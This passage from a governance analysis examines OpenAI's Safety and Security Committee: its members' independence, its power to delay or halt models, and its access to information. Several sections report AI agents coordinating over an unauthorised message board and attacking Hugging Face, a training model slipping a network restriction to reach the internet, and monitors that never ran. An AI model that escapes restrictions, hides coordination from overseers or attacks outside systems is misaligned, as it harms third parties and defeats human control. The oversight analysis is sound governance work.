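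OpenAI takes a generous view of independence. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* described every director of the Foundation except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain takes a stricter view and lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
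- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince lead two financial companies, Nubank and BNY, that are both OpenAI customers.

All six sit on the commercial board, which had nine members when the group wrote, so an independent majority requires five. Altman can't count as independent because he is the chief executive, and the list shows no ties for three of the others (Nakasone, Seligman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann). OpenAI therefore complies only if at least two of the remaining five count as independent, and the board itself decides whether they do.

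Some of the five ties are more worrying than others. A bank that uses ChatGPT would hardly suffer if OpenAI held back a model for two months, and it has its own reasons to want secure software. Companies such as Sierra and Quora build products on OpenAI's models, so a delay could hold up improvements to those products. These are guesses about incentives, since neither OpenAI nor its customers have published what the relationships are worth to each side.

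On the SSC itself, the customer objection applies only to D'Angelo, because Taylor, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince are not known to be members. *OpenAI Report Card* describes another tie of his. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal equity. This became public through the Musk lawsuit, and the page calls it part of a pattern of self-dealing. A supplier's shareholder has a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, but D'Angelo's stake does not prove that he influenced the contract, and he may have stepped aside from the decision.

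Altman's outside interests are much larger. According to the same page, he holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and a US House committee has opened an investigation. He has no vote on the SSC, but he is one of the eleven directors on the board it belongs to.

Paragraph 15 covers the commercial board, not the SSC, and the memorandum has no similar test for the committee's members beyond the condition on its chair. OpenAI has also promised conflict-of-interest policies for the whole enterprise, but Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. The group asked OpenAI to publish which directors it considers independent and what standard it applies, and had earlier urged the attorneys general to examine the board's decisions about directors' independence. The request to the attorneys general seems the most useful of the group's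 requests here, because a regulator can see documents that the public can't and has no seat on the board.

### The Foundation's stake and its warrant

A director with no personal ties to OpenAI still serves a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on the company. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. It also holds a warrant for more shares if the share value rises tenfold, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

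Tenfold growth over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. The $130 billion stake implied a company worth about $500 billion, so the target is about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Investors already valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, although that figure includes $122 billion of new money.

Not For Private Gain feared that the warrant's incentive for speed could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The size of this problem depends partly on terms that outsiders haven't seen. The group describes a rise in value over the next 15 years, while Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* describes a rise of more than tenfold "after 15 years". If the warrant pays as soon as the value reaches the target, it rewards getting there early, but if it depends on the value at the end of the 15 years, a high price in 2030 would earn nothing by itself.

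Either way, a three-month delay makes little difference to a 15-year target. A disaster that ruined OpenAI would make the warrant worthless, so holding the warrant gives the Foundation some reason to be careful. The critics' worry makes more sense if the directors believe that whoever leads in the next year or two will dominate the industry, because a short delay could then seem to put the whole $5 trillion at risk.

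In theory, paragraph 8 keeps the warrant out of safety decisions. The Foundation is a stockholder of the commercial company, so the ban on considering stockholders' financial interests, read literally, covers the Foundation's own gains. But a director could still weigh those gains by reasoning that more money for the Foundation means more money for its mission. The warrant is a weaker temptation than personal equity because it pays the charity and not its directors, but it affects all five members of the SSC, including the two with no commercial seat.

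### Whether independence excludes the people who know most

Strict independence makes it harder to find members with technical expertise. The people who best understand a frontier model are usually those who built it, and most others with comparable knowledge have worked for, invested in or advised an AI company. A committee that excluded all of them might be independent but unable to follow a technical briefing. The first SSC had the opposite problem, since many of its members were experts who worked for the company.

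One reply is that a person can give the committee information without having a vote. The head of preparedness can present test results, answer questions and leave before the decision. Under the memorandum, Kolter is already a non-voting observer on the commercial board and receives whatever information its directors regularly get. The staff and consulting experts that Not For Private Gain calls for would also give the SSC's directors access to technical knowledge they lack.

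The SSC's present membership also suggests that, at least on this committee, technical knowledge has not depended on members with commercial seats. Its two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, are the two members without one. The other three also bring useful experience. D'Angelo runs a technology company, Nakasone has a background in cyber security, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel. Not For Private Gain made the related point in 2025 that OpenAI had not selected its directors with safety oversight in mind.

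Christiano comes close to the new director that the advocates asked for. He passes the test of independence from management, having left OpenAI in 2021, and he has no seat on the commercial board. His financial independence is less clear, because the OpenAI Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he holds any equity from his years at OpenAI. His appointment is a weaker point, since nine of the ten directors on the board that chose him also sat on the commercial board.

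Christiano is also unlikely to approve things out of optimism. On the day of his appointment, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the board and the company's leaders were taking the issues seriously.

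OpenAI presents his appointment as evidence that it wants to hear disagreement. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and wrote that people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. OpenAI could have found a safer choice if it only wanted a compliant committee. But he has one of five votes, so the company can benefit from his reputation even if the other members always outvote him.

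His other job shows how few people have this kind of expertise. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation stated that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal does not limit his work on the SSC. It addresses the risk that an OpenAI director might influence official tests of OpenAI's or its competitors' models. But it also means the government can no longer use his expertise for any model evaluation, including those of other companies' models.

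## Authority to delay or stop a model

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano may be as independent as a critic could ask, but they can't stop a dangerous model unless their committee has the authority to. A safety body's authority depends on how binding its decisions are and which stages of a model's life cycle they cover.

### Five grades of power

A safety body's say can take roughly five forms, from weakest to strongest:

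| Grade | What the body can do | If the body does nothing | Who can overrule it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | Hear about a plan and comment on it | The project goes ahead | The managers, who need not give a reason |
| Recommendation | Propose a decision that the managers have to consider | The managers decide without it | The manager who makes the decision |
| Delay | Hold up a project for a set time, or until someone has dealt with a concern | The project goes ahead | Whoever can declare the delay over |
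| Approval | Give or refuse the consent that a project needs | The project waits | Only someone above the body, such as the full board |
| Halt | Stop a project, including one already under way | The project continues | Only someone above the body, such as the full board |

A right of approval is the only form of authority that stops a project when the safety body does nothing. This matters for a committee of part-time directors, because managers can avoid a halt by moving quickly or by not mentioning the project. If they need the committee's consent, they have to go to it. But an approval right works only at fixed points, such as the start of a training run, so the body also needs the power to halt a run if the model begins to behave dangerously partway through.

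The strength of a power to delay depends on who decides when the delay ends. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the SSC and the full board the power to delay a model until safety concerns have been addressed, but it did not say in its announcement who judges whether they have been. If the committee does, the delay could last for years and would amount to a halt, whereas managers could end it within hours if the decision is theirs.

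METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of these policies. But a company's promise to halt gives no particular person or safety body the authority to enforce it, and the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't fit any of the five grades because it has power over directors rather than models. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors, who would then have to instruct the managers. That could work against a run of bad decisions, but it is slow if the release is next week. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from Anthropic's share prospectus who has the final say on releasing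 a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, didn't think he had seen any explicit rule that such decisions go to the board.

### Paragraphs 9 and 11 of the California memorandum

Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum preserves the authorities that the nonprofit's board gave the SSC on 15 September 2024, including oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". It also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the commercial company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must give the Attorney General the contract and any material amendments.

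This looks like the strongest kind of protection, but the wording leaves room for something weaker. "Effective" could mean that the right has to work in practice, or that the committee has approval in effect but not in form, for instance because managers wouldn't go ahead over its objection. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. That practice is publicly known mainly from the 2024 announcement, which describes a power to delay, and a 2025 framework under which the SSC can review decisions. Neither requires a model to wait for the committee's consent. If the contract copies the old practice, the approval right may be little more than a chance to object.

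Paragraph 11 is narrower and clearer. The SSC's power to halt a release applies even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

The last part matters because those thresholds leave a lot out. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It dropped persuasion as a category, and it treats a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction as a subject for research. A model could stay below every threshold and still worry the committee for either reason.

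The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under paragraph 11, the SSC could still block the model's release.

### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

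The memorandum describes what the SSC may do, while the Preparedness Framework describes how OpenAI's managers reach a decision in the first place:

1. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of senior employees. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also report on the safeguards.
2. SAG assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stronger protections.
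3. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports and information. "Where necessary", the board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

SAG can only make recommendations. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members and chair, usually for a year at a time, and can also make decisions without SAG's participation. Under the framework, SAG can't "filibuster", or block a decision by refusing to finish its review.

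The board, not the SSC, can reverse a decision. The text was written before OpenAI's restructuring gave the company two boards. "The board" presumably means the nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the commercial one.

The framework and the memorandum also set different defaults. Under the framework, a release can go ahead once the chief executive approves it, unless someone intervenes, whereas a true approval right would make it wait for the SSC. The memorandum is newer and OpenAI signed it with a state, so it should prevail where they conflict. But an employee who relied only on the framework would not learn that the company needs the committee's consent.

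On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, prompted by the Hugging Face attack and early test results from a model called Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead. Three months after the announcement, the April 2025 version still seemed to be the latest public version, and Stokel-Walker was still describing its chain of decisions on 19 November.

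It's not obvious who has to approve the new version. In September 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework "approved by the Safety and Security Committee" (SSC). Under the 2025 text, SAG recommends changes and the chief executive or his delegate decides, as with any other decision. If the SSC has no vote on the new version, managers can change the thresholds without the committee's approval, although paragraph 11 would still let it halt a release that the new thresholds allowed.

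In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's AI safety law and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. OpenAI (2026) maintained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. But the critics have a point, since the newer framework covers less and yet has clearer legal force, as California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it.

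### One model through four stages

Suppose OpenAI builds a model that is unusually good at hacking. The model could make existing dangers significantly worse, which puts it at the framework's High threshold, but it could not create a new kind of danger, which would put it at the Critical threshold. Who could stop the model depends on what stage it is at.

1. **Training.** Managers can stop the run, and the chief executive has the last word. SAG can ask for deeper tests. If the model became Critical, the framework would require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The SSC's oversight covers "model development", so its approval right probably extends to training. Paragraph 11 is less helpful, because the most drastic measure it names is halting a release. The committee could argue that pausing a run is just another way to reduce risk, and managers could argue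 that it goes beyond anything in the text.
2. **Testing.** To find out what a model can do, testers use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so a test can be riskier than a release. Yet this is the stage with the least visible control. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 come when a model moves to a new stage, and OpenAI counts training and testing as a single stage, research. A model can therefore go from training to testing without passing one. The Hugging Face attack began at this stage. It is unclear whether the SSC has to approve a dangerous test, or whether anyone has to tell it about one.
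3. **Internal deployment.** The framework covers important agents that only employees use, and it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before OpenAI deploys this one widely in-house. SAG recommends and the chief executive or his delegate decides. The SSC's approval right probably applies, since paragraph 9 mentions deployment without limiting it to customers. Its power to halt a "release" may not, because people don't usually say that a company has released a product to its own staff.
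4. **Public release.** Here the SSC's authority is clearest. The chief executive may have approved the model and every threshold may permit it, and the committee can still halt it. But the public texts don't settle whether the committee can recall a model that is already out. OpenAI's 2024 announcement promised the SSC briefings on "major" releases, and it did not define which releases are major.

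The SSC's power is therefore best documented at the end of the process, after OpenAI has paid for training and used the model in-house. A halt at that point protects customers and the public from misuse of the model, but not from a model that escapes during a test.

OpenAI has started to add controls earlier in development. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reported from OpenAI's November post that the company has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This makes a halt during testing technically realistic, but it would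 strengthen the SSC only if the committee, or someone who answers to it, can give the order.

### What counts as "safety and security"

All of this assumes that a decision falls under the SSC's authority. The approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", a phrase that also limits paragraph 8 and has no public definition. Not For Private Gain concludes that outsiders don't know what approval rights the committee has in practice.

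Whether to release a model that can break into well-defended systems is a safety decision under any definition, but other cases are less clear. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which managers could treat as an ordinary sale or as a decision about how the military will use a powerful model. It also mentions a rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes the model smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, somebody made an engineering choice that also weakened a safeguard. A narrow definition of a safety decision would leave that choice to the engineers, and the SSC would see only the finished model, months later.

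Two unpublished documents could answer these questions. The first is the board's written consent of September 2024. Paragraph 9 quotes a single phrase from it, introduced by "including", so the full list of the SSC's authorities is evidently longer. The second is the contract containing the approval right. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could easily clarify the right's scope by publishing the relevant language. A company might reasonably worry that a precise public definition would invite lawsuits over every borderline case. That is a reason to draft the definition carefully, but the contract presumably contains some wording already, and the Attorney General should have a copy.

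The ambiguity may sometimes help the committee. An assertive SSC could read "safety and security" broadly and demand a say over military contracts or training methods, and managers would find it awkward to argue that a risky project has nothing to do with safety, though a timid SSC would probably wait for managers to raise issues. Until the text is public, the scope of the right depends a good deal on how assertive the committee's five members are.

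### What the SSC is known to have done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. Besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described many other occasions when the committee's requests for information or "more data prior to final review" had delayed a model.

Those other occasions may be more informative than the formal requests. A question from a committee delays a launch only if the launch has to wait for the answer. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that OpenAI does wait for the SSC, at least for some models. That would make the committee's power in practice closer to approval than the Preparedness Framework implies.

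In his testimony, Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although he can halt a release outright. He may have chosen the word out of politeness, or the committee may prefer to ask first and keep its formal powers in reserve. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the company changed as a result. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" with paragraph 11 based on the testimony. That seems a little generous, since management did not resist either delay.

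OpenAI has documented one earlier review, in September 2024, when the SSC looked at the safety criteria and test results for the o1 model before launch. OpenAI then released the model and did not report any changes made at the committee's request.

### The pauses of 2026

The decisions of August to November 2026 would be a much better test of the SSC, because the models were more dangerous and OpenAI had more to lose by stopping. OpenAI has published a good deal about what it decided, but the committee's role in those decisions is much less clear.

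On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused some of the training and testing. By 18 August it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it planned to release the model soon.

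OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards instead of specifying them first. OpenAI can answer that it did specify safeguards for Astra, though in a blog post rather than in the framework. Under the framework, the chief executive or his delegate had to judge whether those safeguards were good enough, on SAG's advice. Under paragraph 9, that decision should also have needed the SSC's approval, since it is hard to think of an action more closely related to safety and security.

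Another stop came on 20 September, after a model in training got past a network restriction and gained limited internet access. ITHome reported that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

It is unclear whether the SSC ordered any of these steps, approved them or only heard about them afterwards. OpenAI's November post says only that "we" are taking them. OpenAI had said that the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and this was the only specific role that Not For Private Gain could identify. The group did not know whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led up to the attack.

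California's lawsuit gives this question some legal weight, because the SSC belongs to the Foundation, which is one of the defendants. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. If the state proves this, the committee either had no say over the tests, did not know enough about them, or let them continue. The first would suggest widening the committee's scope, the second giving it better information, and the third changing its members.

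The restarts matter more than the pauses for judging the SSC. When managers want to start again, the SSC has to decide whether they are ready while an expensive computing cluster sits idle and competitors move ahead. A record showing that the SSC examined the safeguards before 28 August, and what it asked for, would be good evidence of its authority.

### Whether a rarely used veto is a weak one

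OpenAI's SSC formally requested a delay twice between September 2024 and May 2026. How rare that is depends on how many models it reviewed. David Robinson alone oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches. If the SSC reviewed about as many models in those 20 months, it asked to delay one in six, which would be a fairly high rate.

A committee's veto power may affect decisions even if the committee never uses it. Managers who expect the committee to reject a model without good monitoring will add the monitoring first or move the launch date, and the committee will then have no reason to object. A committee that approves everything would also have no vetoes on record, so critics can't tell the two apart by counting vetoes alone.

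Documents from before the committee's meetings could show whether its veto deters managers. If it does, managers should change their plans as a meeting approaches, for example by delaying a launch three weeks or adding a safeguard because "the SSC will ask about this". If the committee is weak, managers should present finished plans and not have to change them. The delays that Kolter attributed to requests for data are only loosely consistent with deterrence, since managers who expected those questions would have had the data ready.

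Surprises also help show whether a committee has real authority, because managers can't adapt to an objection they don't expect. The test results that led OpenAI to its conclusion about Astra came in over only a few days. When this happens, at least the employees involved should be able to see a committee with real authority act. Someone should have called its members that night or the next morning, and there should be a note of what they decided.

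A safety body might also not use its power because its members expect to lose. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts that he returned within days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a halted model. But anyone who joins the SSC knows how it ended, and may therefore prefer a quiet request to a formal halt.

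Routine approvals would avoid part of this problem. If the company needed a signed decision from the SSC each time it released a major model or resumed training one, the committee would exercise its authority every time, and a refusal would be a less dramatic break with management. The conditions it attached to each approval would also show how much it had demanded, even in years when it refused nothing.

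## Access to information and the staff to use it

A committee can withhold approval only if it knows there is something to approve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company two months after they had begun to coordinate, and no public evidence shows that anyone had told the SSC. A safety body's ability to stop a dangerous project depends partly on how it gets information and whether it has staff with the time and skill to look for it.

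### Four ways of finding out

A safety body can learn what is going on inside a company in four ways:

- Managers brief it. They choose the topics, write the slides and decide how much detail to include.
- It asks. The body has a right to demand a document or an answer, and managers have to provide it.
- It looks for itself. The body or its own staff can open test logs, incident reports and approval records without a manager's help.
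- Employees tell it things directly, with no manager in the room or copied in on the email.

A safety body that only gets briefings from management can't discover problems that managers have missed or withheld. In either case, the briefing looks the same as it would if nothing were wrong.

A right to request information helps when the body already suspects a problem, but directors won't request documents about a problem they have never heard of. The answers can also be incomplete. The California Attorney General alleges in a complaint that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the company has engaged constructively with the state. A committee of OpenAI's own parent organisation should get fuller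 answers than a state that is preparing to sue.

Direct access lets a safety body find things that nobody thought to mention. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents were communicating without permission in the July incident, and around 700 of them joined the attack. If those 1,200 were all the agents in the test, someone who read the logs of five random agents the day after the attack would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one that took part. If the test had included 12,000 agents and the same 700 attackers, reading 50 logs would have given a 95% chance. The reader would also need the expertise to recognise an attack in a log.

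Employees can add what the records leave out, such as whether the engineers who wrote a reassuring report actually believed it.

The SSC gets briefings and can demand reports under the Preparedness Framework. Kolter says it often asks for more data. No public document shows that the committee can access OpenAI's records on its own or that employees can contact it directly.

### What OpenAI's board did not know in 2022 and 2023

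OpenAI's directors had trouble getting information before the SSC existed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined the board in 2021, voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and left the board when he returned. In May 2024, she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they had almost no way to judge how well those processes worked.

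Bret Taylor, who had since become the board's chair, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He pointed to the law firm WilmerHale's independent review, which had ruled out product safety as the cause of the firing. He and another director, Larry Summers, also wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had started as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They added that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

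In their reply, Taylor and Summers dispute how much the ChatGPT launch mattered, but not that the directors learned of it late. Their point about its importance is fair, since few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But they don't really answer Toner's claim about the safety processes, because the board's reasons for firing Altman don't settle whether he had given it accurate information. They could vouch for what Altman told them, but not for anything he left out.

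Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two occasions when OpenAI's directors discovered missing safety approvals that they hadn't been told about. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. According to Hagey, nobody mentioned this during a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors, and one of them heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out.

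Toner's question worked because she knew which approval to check. In the other case, the directors had no reason to ask and were lucky that an employee spoke up. Part-time directors are rarely in the company's offices, so a safety body needs a more reliable way to get information than chance conversations with employees.

### Paragraphs 10 and 13 of the California memorandum

The October 2025 restructuring agreements gave the SSC's chair and the nonprofit some rights to information. Paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's memorandum allows Kolter to attend all meetings of the commercial company's board and its committees. He receives everything the board regularly receives and any additional information it gets about AI safety and security.

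Paragraph 10 lets Kolter see only what the commercial board sees. If managers don't tell that board about an incident, he has no right to hear about it. The paragraph also doesn't cover meetings of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results in more detail. Christiano also observes the commercial board's meetings, but paragraph 10 gives that right only to Kolter, as chair.

Under Delaware law, the two committee members most independent of the business, Kolter and Christiano, have weaker personal rights to see its records than their colleagues. Section 220 of the General Corporation Law lets directors inspect their own company's books and records for purposes related to their role. Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman have this right at the commercial company because they sit on its board, while Kolter and Christiano are not directors there. The Foundation could demand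 records as a shareholder, but shareholders' rights are narrower. It would also have to act through its own board, and most of those directors also sit on the commercial company's board.

Paragraph 13 could help the SSC much more. It entitles the nonprofit to free use of the commercial company's employees, AI models, advanced research and tools, as far as the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. A Support and Services Agreement between the two organisations was to set out the details. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's consent. On a generous reading, the SSC could borrow ten security engineers and have them test an unreleased model.

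It is less clear how much of this the SSC can actually use:

- The paragraph does not mention the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card* treats it as a duty to staff the committee properly, which goes further than the text. The committee would probably have to rely on the nonprofit's board to make a request and to insist on it if the company refused.
- Its examples do not include incident reports, test logs or records of decisions. The list is open-ended, so these could qualify, but managers could argue about it.
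- Access to research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property. This is a reasonable condition, but it also gives managers grounds for restricting what the committee sees.
- Borrowed employees still work for the company. An engineer who expects to return to his old team may hesitate to write a harsh report about it.

OpenAI has not published the agreement. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13 because the nonprofit seemed to lack the staff to do its job. That inference is reasonable, but the company may not be at fault, because it has to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires, and the nonprofit may never have asked for oversight staff.

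### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems, is the best available test of what information reaches the SSC. OpenAI and others have published an unusual amount about who noticed what and when.

The dates below come mainly from Not For Private Gain, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI has published no rule about which incidents must go to the SSC, so the right-hand column is a judgment about what a well-informed committee would have received.

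| Date in 2026 | What happened | What should have reached the SSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Agents begin to use an improvised message board. | Nothing yet, because nobody had noticed |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board but doesn't understand what it means. | An entry in an incident log that the committee's staff could read |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to agents using the board. On-call staff decide that the test need not stop. | A report within a day or two, including the decision to continue |
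| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI's repair also wipes the board. | A report that linked this to the June alert |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. | A request for approval before the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't notice. | Nothing from managers, who did not know; perhaps a warning from someone reading the logs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI contacts it without realising that the agents are its own. | A prompt answer to whether OpenAI's agents could be responsible |
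| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own systems and starts to revoke stolen credentials. | A call to the chair on the same day |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face. | An emergency meeting |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. | The facts known so far and a plan for the investigation |

There is no public evidence that anything reached the SSC before 21 July. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's announcement of that date as its source for the SSC's oversight of the investigation. Three days later, in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson also described a review with outside advisers and SSC oversight. By then the committee could only help find out what had gone wrong.

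The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. The on-call staff may have had understandable reasons for letting the test continue, as they see many alerts and have to decide quickly. But they were deciding whether to continue a test of models with dangerous hacking abilities, which is close to the kind of decision the SSC has a right to approve. The discovery of the message board apparently didn't reach even OpenAI's own safety and security leaders. If so, the people who brief the SSC couldn't have told it about the discovery, however honest they were.

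Someone had to decide to restart the tests on 7 July, so that was a natural point to ask for approval. But the models may not have been on the committee's agenda. OpenAI has described them as research models it did not intend to release, and the SSC's clearest power is over releases.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors, which check what agents write as they reason, did not run on the evaluations in the incident. An SSC that routinely asked which tests were running without monitoring might have learned this in June, even if it did not know about the message board. The SSC's proceedings are confidential, so it may have asked, but if it did, it either got a wrong answer or accepted the lack of monitoring.

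The main outside investigation does little to settle this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack, but not the observation in May or the decision on 27 June. It suits a study of how the agents behaved, but a study of who told the board what would have to run from May to 21 July.

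A similar gap led to a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream company that had to recall its products in 2015 after three people died in a listeria outbreak. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports to the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholder's lawsuit proceed because a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to its business. Unlike Blue Bell, OpenAI has a committee, but a committee alone does not ensure that a weekend alert reaches a director, and no one has shown publicly that OpenAI has a rule for this.

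The Hugging Face incident was also one of many. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to California but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An SSC with good access would have known about the other 50 or so before the state did.

### Staff, expertise and time

Better access would also give the committee far more to read. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's is 91. Both are polished accounts of one incident, written afterward. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most are presumably minor, but someone has to find the few that matter.

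All five known members of the SSC are part-time directors, and at least Kolter, D'Angelo and Christiano have demanding jobs elsewhere. Kolter says in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the committee deals with the whole range of safety and security issues. His examples include cyberattacks, the theft of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model works), biological weapons and users' mental health. The members are strong on AI and cyber security, but none is publicly known as a specialist in biology or mental health.

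The nonprofit had no publicly known oversight staff when Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026. It had made its first full-time hires only in March, for grant programmes and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Its recruits included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads its AI resilience programme, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs its health funding, but neither job involves checking OpenAI's models.

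The shortage may partly reflect how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit. Testifying in Musk v. Altman in May 2026, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked about safety research, and a nonprofit can oversee safety without doing its own research. Still, he did not mention the one safety function that the restructuring agreements explicitly gave the nonprofit.

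The people who would brief the committee have also been changing. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the company had also dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the attack, the fourth safety-focused team it had dissolved in about two years. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and the work may continue elsewhere. But a committee without its own staff loses contacts and knowledge each time a manager it relies on leaves.

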